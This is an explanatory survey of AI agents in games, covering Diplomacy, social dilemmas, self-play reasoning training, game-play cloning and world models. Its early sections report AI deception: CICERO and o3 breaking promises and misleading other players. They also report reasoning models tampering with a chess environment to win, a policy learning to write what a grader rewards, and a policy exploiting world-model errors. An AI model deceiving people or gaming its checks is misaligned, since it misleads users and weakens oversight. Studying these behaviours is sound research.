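In Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. They need allies to make progress, but the rules allow them to break their promises.

Meta's CICERO was the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a strong human level. In 2022 it played 40 online games with 82 people, scored more than twice their average score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan.

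Meta described CICERO as largely honest because it had trained the system to write messages that matched its current plan. But the plan could change later, so CICERO could still break a promise that had matched its plan when it was made. Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI deception* that CICERO also deceived people deliberately. In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea and then promised to defend England there.

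In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied two dozen further games between CICERO and people. They found that CICERO won through better tactics and was worse than people at deceiving and persuading, so its results don't show that it won through skilful deception.

IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* mentions that Alex Duffy added Diplomacy to TextArena. In 2025, Duffy ran Diplomacy matches among 18 general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 won most often, frequently by misleading its allies. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to support it by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow.

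Root.cz reports a similar result from a more recent contest, in which Jacky Liang of OpenRouter ran 30 battle-royale matches, where the last survivor wins, among 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sought truces more than any other model, which weakened its position, while the aggressive Grok 4.1 won most often. With so few matches, the results are more useful as examples of what models can do than as a ranking.

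Researchers can easily find broken promises in Diplomacy records by comparing each message with the orders that followed. Showing that a broken promise was a lie takes more evidence, because the player may have changed plans or written the wrong order. CICERO's stored plans can help researchers tell which happened. With an ordinary language model, they have only its written reasoning, which is weak evidence, as in Werewolf.

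### Stated rules and enforced rules

The rules of Diplomacy permit betrayal, but *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, a 2025 study by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, examined conduct that most people would call cheating. The researchers asked models to win at chess against a far stronger engine. The models had general access to the computer that ran the game, so they could tamper with the game instead of playing it.

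OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried only after they were told in the prompt that normal play would not work. A later version of the study also reported frequent tampering by OpenAI's o3.

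The study shows that some models will ignore the obvious intent of a task when the software allows it, and that a hint can lead others to do the same. The prompt told the models to win and didn't forbid tampering, so the study doesn't show how many would have broken an explicit rule. A tester could measure this by running the same task with and without a clear prohibition, leaving tampering possible in both versions.

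Most game software enforces the rules, so it can't be used to test whether a model would break them. The 1,012 prisoner's dilemma games in the final stage of MindGames contained no recorded errors, probably because players had only two simple choices and the software replaced any invalid one with a default. We can't infer from this whether the agents respect rules. In 339 of the 879 games of Codenames, a word-clue game, a player gave an illegal clue. That ended the game at once, so most of these violations were probably mistakes. A useful test of rule-breaking needs a rule that the model knows, can break and would benefit from breaking.

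### Whether conduct in a game reflects a stable disposition

If a model had a general disposition to cooperate, it should behave similarly in games that pose the same basic problem. The models that Bin Tareaf tested often didn't:

| Player | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Public goods contribution, round 1 | Public goods contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50% | about 50% | about 15% |
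| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who used only the first game would call Qwen3-32B cooperative and Qwen3-4B selfish, but using only the second would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across the eleven models with full results, the correlation between cooperation in the dilemma and final contributions is about −0.3, which is compatible with no relationship given so few models.

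The larger commercial models may be more consistent. In Affonso's trust games, where one player hands over money hoping the other will return some of it, GPT-5 Nano again ranked last and a Claude model first. However, Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates did not make smaller demands in bargaining. Someone choosing a model to negotiate a contract would therefore learn more from bargaining games than from a prisoner's dilemma.

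Wording matters less often than the choice of game, but its effect can be large. Bin Tareaf presented the same information in different ways and found a significant change in 8 of 71 comparisons. In one, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate dropped by 58 percentage points when the two actions appeared in the opposite order. Changes in substance, such as giving the model a selfish character, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. Affonso randomised the order and labels of the options so that no single arrangement would decide the result, but did not test different cover stories, goals or personalities at scale.

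Some models may also be repeating what they have read about a famous game. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always the better choice, three of ten models still defected in the last round. Defecting at the end is the textbook move in the ordinary game, but with the changed payoffs it lowered their scores. Role-play and awareness of being tested can distort the results further, as they can in tests of lying.

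A pattern is more likely to reflect a disposition if it persists when the partner and prompt change. GPT-4 still refused to forgive under most of the rewordings that Akata and colleagues tried, and GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its opponent had just done. But these patterns were found in particular versions of the models, and Affonso found large shifts between versions, so testers would have to check again after every update.

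## Training language models by self-play

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaZero learned to play board games this way. Researchers mostly apply self-play to language models in the hope that a model that learns to win simple games by reasoning will also reason better about mathematics and science.

The usual way to train a model to reason is to give it problems with known answers and reward it for correct responses, so people have to collect the problems and check the answers. A game produces new situations for as long as the model keeps playing, and the environment determines who won.

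An early attempt, SPAG (2024), used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. One player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it, while the other tries to guess it first. SPAG's model played a batch of games and then trained on the records. *SPIRAL* trains its model during play, so the latest version of the model plays each new batch of games.

### How SPIRAL trains a model

SPIRAL uses three games from the TextArena collection: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources that they value differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

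The same model plays as both players, and its prompt identifies which player it is. On each turn, it writes out its reasoning and puts its move in a marked box. The software passes only the move to the game. When the game ends, the winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Earlier moves earn no reward.

A policy gradient method then makes the winner's turns more likely and the loser's less likely. The change to the model's parameters is proportional to:

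Σ A × ∇ log π(y | s, p)

Here y is everything the model wrote on a turn, s is the state of the game, p is the seat, and π is the probability the model gives to y. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make y more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. The sum runs over all the turns of both players.

All of a player's turns in a game get the same advantage, so training also makes a blunder more likely if the player went on to win. Blunders lead to losses more often than wins, so the errors in credit should average out over many games. Because y includes the reasoning, training reinforces the reasoning along with the move.

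### Why each seat has its own baseline

Moving first is a big help in tic-tac-toe. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses 30%, an average reward of 0.40. A win from that seat says less about the quality of play than a win from the other. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the rewards, called a baseline, for each seat in each game, and measures every result against it:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

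A = R − b

R is the reward, b is the baseline, and α, which SPIRAL sets at 0.95, determines how slowly the baseline moves. If the first player's baseline is 0.40 and the first player wins, the new baseline is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.43, and the advantage is 0.57. The possible results are:

| Result | First player's new baseline | First player's advantage | Second player's new baseline | Second player's advantage |
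|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 0.43 | +0.57 | −0.43 | −0.57 |
| Draw | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Second player wins | 0.33 | −1.33 | −0.33 | +1.33 |

An unexpected win changes the model more than twice as much as an expected one, and a draw counts against the player who had the better starting position.

A single baseline for both seats would be useless because the games are zero-sum, so the average reward across the two seats is always zero. The first player's replies would then get an average training signal of +0.40 regardless of their content, and the second player's would get −0.40. These signals cancel out in the long run, but each training step uses only 128 samples, so they add noise.

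Without the baselines, the models' reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters a turn to almost nothing, which *SPIRAL* calls "thinking collapse". A poker reply might contain only the boxed answer "bet". Accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The paper usually puts the collapse at around 200 training steps, though it also gives figures as early as 100. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

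It is less clear why noise should lead a model to stop reasoning, or why the baselines make so much difference. In the tic-tac-toe example, subtracting the baseline of 0.40 reduces the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.84.

### What the models gained

SPIRAL trained each model for 400 steps, which took about 25 hours on eight high-end processors for the smallest model. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general academic knowledge. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

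| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, trained to continue text but with little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points. The Llama model, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, already trained on reasoning, gained 1.4. Self-play beat imitation on average for all five models, though imitation did better on two of the Llama model's mathematics tests.

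Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the improvement seen with three games. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by nine points, to 43.4%, on tests that are mostly mathematics. That is a remarkable gain from a game with three cards and thirty possible plays. Either the model learned a very general habit from the game, or it could already do much of the mathematics and needed only a little training to show it.

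### Fixed opponents and changes in reasoning

SPIRAL also trained models against opponents that never improved. Training against random moves made performance collapse. Training against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off and stayed below those from self-play.

When the model was trained against Gemini, its win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. During self-play, it won 51–52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. *SPIRAL* interprets this as a sign that the model trained against Gemini was exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses, while self-play kept the model learning. The win rates can't show this, because a model that is improving will also win more against a fixed opponent, and any model will score about 50% against a recent copy of itself, even if it has stopped learning. The lower benchmark scores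 after training against fixed opponents are better evidence that models learn less from them.

To find out what self-play changes, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits in 290 records of play and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems: calculating expected values, working through a problem case by case, and spotting patterns. An expected-value calculation in poker, for example, shows that a player who holds the jack and faces a bet will lose two chips by calling and one by folding, so folding is better.

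| Habit, late in training | Share of games | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected value calculation | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

*SPIRAL* concludes that the habits carried over from the games. They may have, but splitting a problem into cases is standard in mathematics, and a model could do it more often just because it had started writing longer solutions. A better test would be to train one model on games that require case analysis and another on games that don't, then compare how they solve the same problems.

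### Making and checking new games

A model soon has little left to learn from three small games. Two good players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and a draw gives little information about which moves were good. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that draws rose from about 10% of games early in training on SPIRAL's three games to 25–31% by the end. They write that MARSHAL (2026), another self-play project for language models, extends the approach to several games and aims to improve reasoning among multiple agents. They also write that both MARSHAL and SPIRAL identified the supply of games as their main limit.

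GameSmith has a language model, GPT-5, invent and program new games within three templates based on the three SPIRAL games. The templates' fixed code deals the cards, shows each player what they may see and assigns the rewards. GPT-5 writes only a few functions, such as the one that decides who has won, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

A program then tests each game by playing it repeatedly from fixed random starts, usually 20 to 60 per check. It confirms, for example, that the rewards add up to zero and that changing one player's hidden cards doesn't change what the other player sees.

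These checks would miss a game that gave the win to the wrong player, and training on such a game would teach the model to lose. A second model, Qwen3-32B, therefore programs the same game from the same description, without seeing GPT-5's version. Another program makes the same moves in both versions and rejects the game if any result differs. Li and colleagues tested the whole procedure by planting errors in the three original games, and it caught all 30 faulty versions. Three of these had the winner and loser swapped, and only the comparison between versions caught them.

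Two programs can still contain the same misreading of the description. The researchers checked ten games by hand and found that eight matched their descriptions exactly. One of the other two rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

The procedure produced 26 new games. In one, a player who completes a line loses, and in another, a poker hand's value is the remainder after dividing the sum of its cards by a fixed number. With the three originals, there are 29 families and 336 variants. Only 163 of the variants change the rules or the size of the game, while the other 173 change how the game appears in text, such as the symbols on the board.

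### A baseline for hundreds of games

SPIRAL's baselines work poorly with so many variants if the model plays each one only a few times. Each baseline starts at zero and moves only 5% of the way towards each new result, so after five games the starting value still has 77% of the weight.

Li and colleagues pool what the model has learned across variants:

b = (K × ȳ + κ × m) ÷ (K + κ)

K is the number of other games in the current batch with the same rules, size and seat, and ȳ is their average result. The prediction m comes from a simple statistical model that estimates the result from the rules, size and seat, and is fitted to earlier games of every variant. The constant κ sets how much weight the prediction gets.

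The researchers play each variant five times per batch and set κ to 4, so the batch average ȳ and the prediction m count equally in the baseline. If a player in this seat won three of the other four games and lost one, ȳ is 0.5. If m is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win has an advantage of 0.7. GameSmith also estimates the value of the position before each move, on a scale from −1 to 1, and subtracts half of it. If the player wins from a position worth 0.6, the move gets an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.7, because the player was already likely to win.

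In a test with the model's parameters frozen, the pooled baseline had a mean squared error of 0.096, compared with 0.129 for the prediction alone and 0.240 for the batch average alone. Self-play on the new games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's benchmark results by 2.4 points with the pooled baseline, but by only 0.2 points with SPIRAL's baselines.

### How much the games add

GameSmith trains a model in two stages. The model first imitates Qwen3-32B's play, including its written reasoning, and then improves through self-play. For the imitation stage, Li and colleagues compared examples from the new games with examples from SPIRAL's three games and from ordinary reasoning problems. They used the same teacher, answer format and amount of text for all three. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects and positions.

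| Model | Before training | Imitation: three SPIRAL games | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: new games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of Qwen3-4B-Base's total gain of 19.4 points comes from imitating a larger model's play in the three old games, which adds 15.1 points. The new games add 1.9 points and self-play adds 2.4.

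The new games also have only a small advantage over non-game problems, which bring the model to 60.8, 1.7 points lower. About 90% of the gain from imitation is therefore available without any games. More than half of the 1.7 points comes from two mathematics contests, which make up 113 of the more than 4,200 questions in the whole set. The advantage is probably not just luck, because it is about 3 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B. But Mistral-Nemo did 5.8 points better with the non-game problems.

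The new games have a practical advantage, since nobody has to write or check answers for them. Training on them also led to surprisingly high mathematics scores. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 on the mathematics tests after imitating play in the new games and 40.6 after training on the ordinary problems, although 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games require arithmetic, which may explain why they raised mathematics scores more than the old games did. It doesn't explain why they raised scores more than mathematics problems did, so a better selection of problems might close the gap.

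In the self-play stage, twelve runs took about 9,100 processor-hours, or roughly 760 each, compared with about 22 for each of the sixteen runs in the imitation stage. The self-play scores come from selected points during training, apparently the best of seven, while the imitation scores come from the end. This selection can't explain the whole gain for Qwen3-4B-Base, because the model stayed above its starting score at every point tested.

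Li and colleagues didn't follow imitation with reinforcement learning on the non-game problems. Developers could do this because the problems have known answers, and many already do. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 64.9 is better than a developer would get by spending the same amount on non-game problems.

### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

Winning a game doesn't show whether the reasoning behind the win would be useful elsewhere. A poker player can win by remembering that a king beats a queen, which doesn't help with algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that two features of game training limit transfer: models learn habits tied to a particular game, and the rules never change during play, whereas each step in a mathematics problem can create a new problem to solve.

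Stratagem uses SPIRAL's three games but has GPT-4 grade the reasoning, then adjusts the advantage:

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The score φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The score ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. If a win has an advantage of 0.57, a φ of 0.9 and a ψ of 0.5 raise it to about 0.61. A φ of 0.2 and a ψ of −0.5 lower it to about 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from the win.

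The formula also multiplies negative advantages by φ, which has an odd effect on losses. A player who reasons abstractly and loses gets the full penalty, while one who relies on game-specific rules of thumb and loses may get none. The φ score therefore makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, whether the advantage is positive or negative, and only ψ directly rewards a quality of the reasoning.

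Feng and colleagues report that Stratagem improves greatly on SPIRAL. On the eight benchmarks that SPIRAL used, Qwen3-4B-Base averages 33.1% before training, 37.5% after their own run of SPIRAL and 43.3% after Stratagem. However, the original *SPIRAL* paper reported 44.5% for the same model. Feng and colleagues used about 30 processor-hours, compared with about 200 in the original, so Stratagem may work better than SPIRAL when computing time is limited. Their results don't show that it would beat SPIRAL if both had as much computing time as the original.

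The model may also learn to write what the grader rewards. GPT-4's grading instructions list phrases such as "expected value" and "by Bayes' theorem" as signs of good reasoning. In one poker example that Feng and colleagues praise as a formal calculation, the model says that folding has no expected loss and calling risks two chips. In Kuhn poker, calling can lose only one chip more than folding, whether or not the ante is counted, so the comparison is wrong. Claude and Gemini models mostly agreed with GPT-4's grades, and human judges also rated Stratagem's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's. This is evidence that the grades measure abstraction, but abstract reasoning can still be wrong.

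### Reasons to doubt the transfer

Some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. A base model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it never puts its answer in the required box or keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Training on games that require a boxed move would fix this without improving the model's mathematics.

SPIRAL's results in other games suggest that self-play can raise a model's win rate by teaching it to make usable moves. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash at Pig Dice, a game with a lot of luck. After self-play on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe teaches almost nothing about when to stop rolling dice, so the base model was probably failing to make usable moves before training. An instruction-tuned model also won 97.6%. Across six games, the instruction-tuned model won 57.6%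 on average, and the model trained by self-play on all three of SPIRAL's training games won 59.5%. Ordinary instruction training could therefore have given the base model much of what it gained from self-play.

The mathematics scores point the same way. All three teams tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

| Study | Before training | After the full method |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | 73.4% | 78.2% |
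| Stratagem | 65.8% | 76.0% |

In GameSmith, the same model scored 63.2% before training and 79.4% after imitating play in the new games. The reported scores for the untrained model differ by ten points, while those for the trained models are within about three. Prompts and settings evidently affect the untrained model much more than the trained ones, so a team that gets a low starting score will report a larger gain.

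Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by removing the reasoning from their training examples and keeping only the boxed moves. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell from 45.5 to 28.8 because it had learned to answer immediately. Copying the answer format therefore isn't enough, but the test doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from format. A more direct check would be to train a model to write out its reasoning and box its answer on very easy questions, then see how much its scores rise.

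Scores on small tests are noisy. AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 30 problems a year, so when Feng and colleagues report that Stratagem raised the score on the 2024 contest from 10% to 20%, the model solved six problems instead of three. Their run of SPIRAL lowered the score on another contest, AMC 2023, from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems. The contest scores in the SPIRAL paper itself are steadier because they average 32 attempts at each problem, but over 40% of its 10.5-point gain still comes from contests with about 100 problems in total.

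Transfer failed most clearly with Mistral-Nemo. After the model was trained to imitate play in SPIRAL's three games, its average mathematics score fell from 16.1 to 12.3, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 32.2 to 16.9. With the new games, its GPQA-Diamond score still fell, to 20.1, although its average over all 13 benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. Li and colleagues describe Mistral-Nemo as the weakest of their four models, but its overall starting score was only 2.4 points below that of Qwen3-4B-Base, which improved a great deal. The model family may therefore matter more than the model's general ability before training.

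The models trained in these three studies have at most about 12 billion parameters, and most belong to the Qwen family. The largest gains went to base models, which have the most to learn from further training. Frontier models have already had extensive training in reasoning, and the DeepSeek model, the closest case here, gained only 1.4 points. The evidence supports self-play as an inexpensive source of reasoning practice for some small models, but gives little reason to expect a similar gain in frontier models.

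### Effects on competitiveness and honesty

A model that trains only on zero-sum games gets a reward for beating its opponent and never for helping. This is true even in Simple Negotiation, where a trade can benefit both players but only the player who gains more gets the +1. A model therefore does better to refuse a good deal that helps the other side more. Poker also rewards successful bluffs. The habits of refusing such deals and bluffing might carry over to a model's other work, just as its reasoning might.

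The three studies don't test this. They measure performance in mathematics, science, logic, programming and games. SPIRAL comes closest, with a game called Truth and Deception. Its model won 49.6% of these games against Gemini before training and 84% afterwards. But the model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%, and the instruction-tuned model won 75.5%, so practice at bluffing probably explains little of the improvement.

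The experiment by He and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Training on hidden-role games led a small model to lie outright less but conceal and evade more. These games demand much more deception than tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, so the result may not apply to SPIRAL or GameSmith. Researchers could check by testing a model with a public goods game and an honesty test before and after self-play, and comparing it with a copy trained on non-game problems.

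## Training agents on recorded play and in learned worlds

Self-play needs a game that a program can run thousands of times and score automatically. Few commercial video games allow this, but people have recorded enormous amounts of their own play. Developers can train a model to copy these players and then let it practise in the game or in a learned simulation of it. Many of them hope that an agent that can play many games will eventually be able to control a robot or an ordinary computer.

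### From a recording to training data

At 20 frames a second, a minute of Minecraft play produces 1,200 frames, and the recording software must pair each one with the player's keys and mouse movements at that moment. If the software records a jump two frames late, it pairs the jump with a frame in which the player is already in the air. A model that copies the recording will then jump too late.

Developers also cut material that a model shouldn't copy, such as loading screens, pause menus and idle time. They can't remove every menu, because players need some of them, for example to make tools in Minecraft. A model trained on a lot of idle time learns to do nothing. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) kept only stretches of play with some input in at least half of the time steps, which made up 55% of its footage. This rule probably also removed some stretches where the player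 was sensibly waiting.

A recording shows a player's actions but not their goals. *SIMA 2* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes two ways of adding the goals. In one, people played freely and described their actions afterwards. In the other, one person watched the screen and gave instructions, which a second person carried out. The second method links words to actions more reliably, because the instruction came first. The team then cut most of the recordings into short spans with one instruction each.

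Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions by minimising:

L(θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g)

Here aₜ is the player's action at time t, o₁ to oₜ are the frames so far, g is the goal if there is one, and π is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to the action. An action the policy gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, and one it gave 10% adds 2.3.

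### How small errors compound

The loss measures how well the policy copies people in situations that people reached. Once the policy plays by itself, a small mistake can take it into a situation that few players reached, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one action out of 1,000 and can never recover from it. After a minute, or 1,200 actions, the chance that it is still on course is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. If the chance of a mistake is ε per step, the expected number of steps spent off course in an episode of T steps is roughly εT²/2, as long as εT is small. Doubling the length of the episode therefore roughly quadruples that number. This is a worst case, because recordings also show players recovering from mistakes, such as by climbing out of a hole they fell into, and a policy can learn from those examples.

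*Cortex* (2026), a study of behaviour cloning in the shooting game Quake, credits an earlier method, DAgger, with formalising this problem. DAgger lets the policy play, has an expert say what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. This takes a lot of the expert's time. Several game projects instead follow cloning with reinforcement learning, so that the agent learns from the results of its own mistakes.

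### Learning from video without recorded controls

Most gameplay videos online don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to infer them. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their inputs. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. The model infers a player's action from the frames before and after it. For example, if the view swings to the right, the player probably moved the mouse to the right. Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one, because the later frames show the action's result.

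The inverse dynamics model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings it had not seen. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of labelled play, which cost about $2,000, would have worked about as well. The researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered it to 70,000 by removing other game modes and stretches with logos or a picture of the player's face. The inverse dynamics model labelled this video with actions, and a policy learned to imitate them.

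The clone played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, while the paid players made 5.44. It was more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Gathering one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so a policy that chose at random whether to attack in each frame would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries. After about 1.3 million episodes of practice, an agent that started from the clone made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. The training penalised the agent for behaving too differently from the original clone. Without this penalty it stopped making progress, probably because it forgot skills before they became useful.

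NitroGen, a model from NVIDIA and several universities, learns from videos that show the player's inputs. Some players display a picture of their controller on the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The practice began mainly among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of these videos. Their software finds the controller by comparing each video with about 300 pictures of common designs, and a second model reads the buttons and joysticks. *Cortex* points out that the software reads the actions from the picture, whereas inverse dynamics infers them from their effects. The researchers hid the controller before training so that the policy couldn't read the actions from the screen.

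After filtering, 40,000 hours remained from more than 1,000 games, with 15 games accounting for over 15,000 of those hours. When checked against recorded inputs, the labels were right for 96% of button readings but less accurate for joysticks.

To test NitroGen on unfamiliar games, the team left one game out of training and then fine-tuned the model on recordings of that game. They compared it with a model of the same design trained only on those recordings. In a game with randomly generated levels, the NitroGen model completed 10% more tasks on average, and in a three-dimensional role-playing game it completed 25% more. With only 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to the game.

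NitroGen's reported gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 61% would count as a gain of about 52%. The headline figure of "up to 52%" comes from one kind of task in one of two games, after training on that game. The results suggest that NitroGen learned some general skills at fighting and moving around, but they don't show that it can play an unfamiliar game well without further training.

### SIMA 2 and self-generated practice

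SIMA 2 starts from a small version of Google's Gemini model, which can already process language and images. It receives the screen and an instruction, and writes out its reasoning, replies to the user, and keyboard and mouse actions. Recordings of play don't contain a player's reasoning, so the team used a larger Gemini model to add matching reasoning and dialogue to a small set of them. The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

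Gemini's language ability makes the agent more flexible. When a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 interpreted this as the red house. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although its recordings contained only English instructions. But without training on play, the same small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the game tasks, and a larger one at only 7.0%.

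In games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players. *SIMA 2* also reports tests in two games that were not in the agent's gameplay training data: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. In both, it beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. ASKA is the stricter test of unfamiliar play because it came out only in 2024, while Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft.

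People new to these games succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. These figures cover only first attempts, because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks. If people had played for an hour first, the comparison would probably be much less favourable to SIMA 2.

The team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model generated tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model used the video to score each attempt from 0 to 100. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores would agree with a small set of human judgements. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it earned passing scores on less than a quarter at first and on all of them by the end. Its average score was higher than that of experienced players.

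The same Gemini scorer supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that scorer rewards. In a separate, more convincing demonstration, a person gave instructions to an agent that had practised in this way, and it got much further through ASKA than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

Training on play also reduced the Gemini model's scores by 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a set of graduate-level science questions, both as a share of the original score. The science loss seems substantial for an agent that is supposed to combine action with reasoning, though the team calls both losses modest.

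### Practising inside a learned game

Practice in a real environment can be slow, and a half-trained robot can hurt someone. An agent can instead practise inside a world model, which predicts what a player would see after each action. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 this way, using 2,541 hours of Minecraft play from the VPT project's paid players.

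Dreamer 4 first trains a world model to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's action. It then trains a policy to copy the players' actions, and learns to predict when they will complete a task. Finally, the policy practises in the world model, starting each run from a recorded moment. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame and predicts the reward, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning uses the predicted rewards to improve the policy, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that copied the players.

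The world model trained on 2,541 hours of video with recorded actions for only 100 of those hours responded to a player's controls almost as accurately as a version that had recorded actions for all 2,541.

Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft requires a long series of steps and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The results below come from the VPT and Dreamer 4 experiments:

| Player | Practice after cloning | Length of game | Games with a diamond |
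|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only | none | 60 minutes | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | in the learned game | 60 minutes | 0.7% |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | in the real game | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
| People | | 10 minutes | 15% |

Dreamer 4 succeeded in about seven of every 1,000 games, guided by a fixed list of intermediate tasks. This is impressive because the agent had never played the real game before the test, but it is far below what VPT achieved by practising in the real game. Dreamer 4's gains are clearer at an earlier stage, where it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a clone built on Google's Gemma 3 model.

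Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. That comparison counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found for VPT. Their policy trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, which makes the ratio about 28. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer had already learned to find diamonds without any human recordings, by practising in the game itself.

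### Policies that exploit the model's errors

Human players tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4's learned model of Minecraft and completed 14. In the best earlier model they completed five, partly because it filled the world with structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change incorrectly.

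Training will reinforce any action that exploits a mistake in the learned game, just as it would with a bug in a game's code. Suppose careful mining finds a diamond in 2% of real games and spinning the camera in front of a rock never does. If the learned game sometimes turns a rock into a diamond when the camera spins, spinning might succeed there 5% of the time. Training would then favour spinning, even though it is useless in the real game.

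*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average reward of a policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) its average reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

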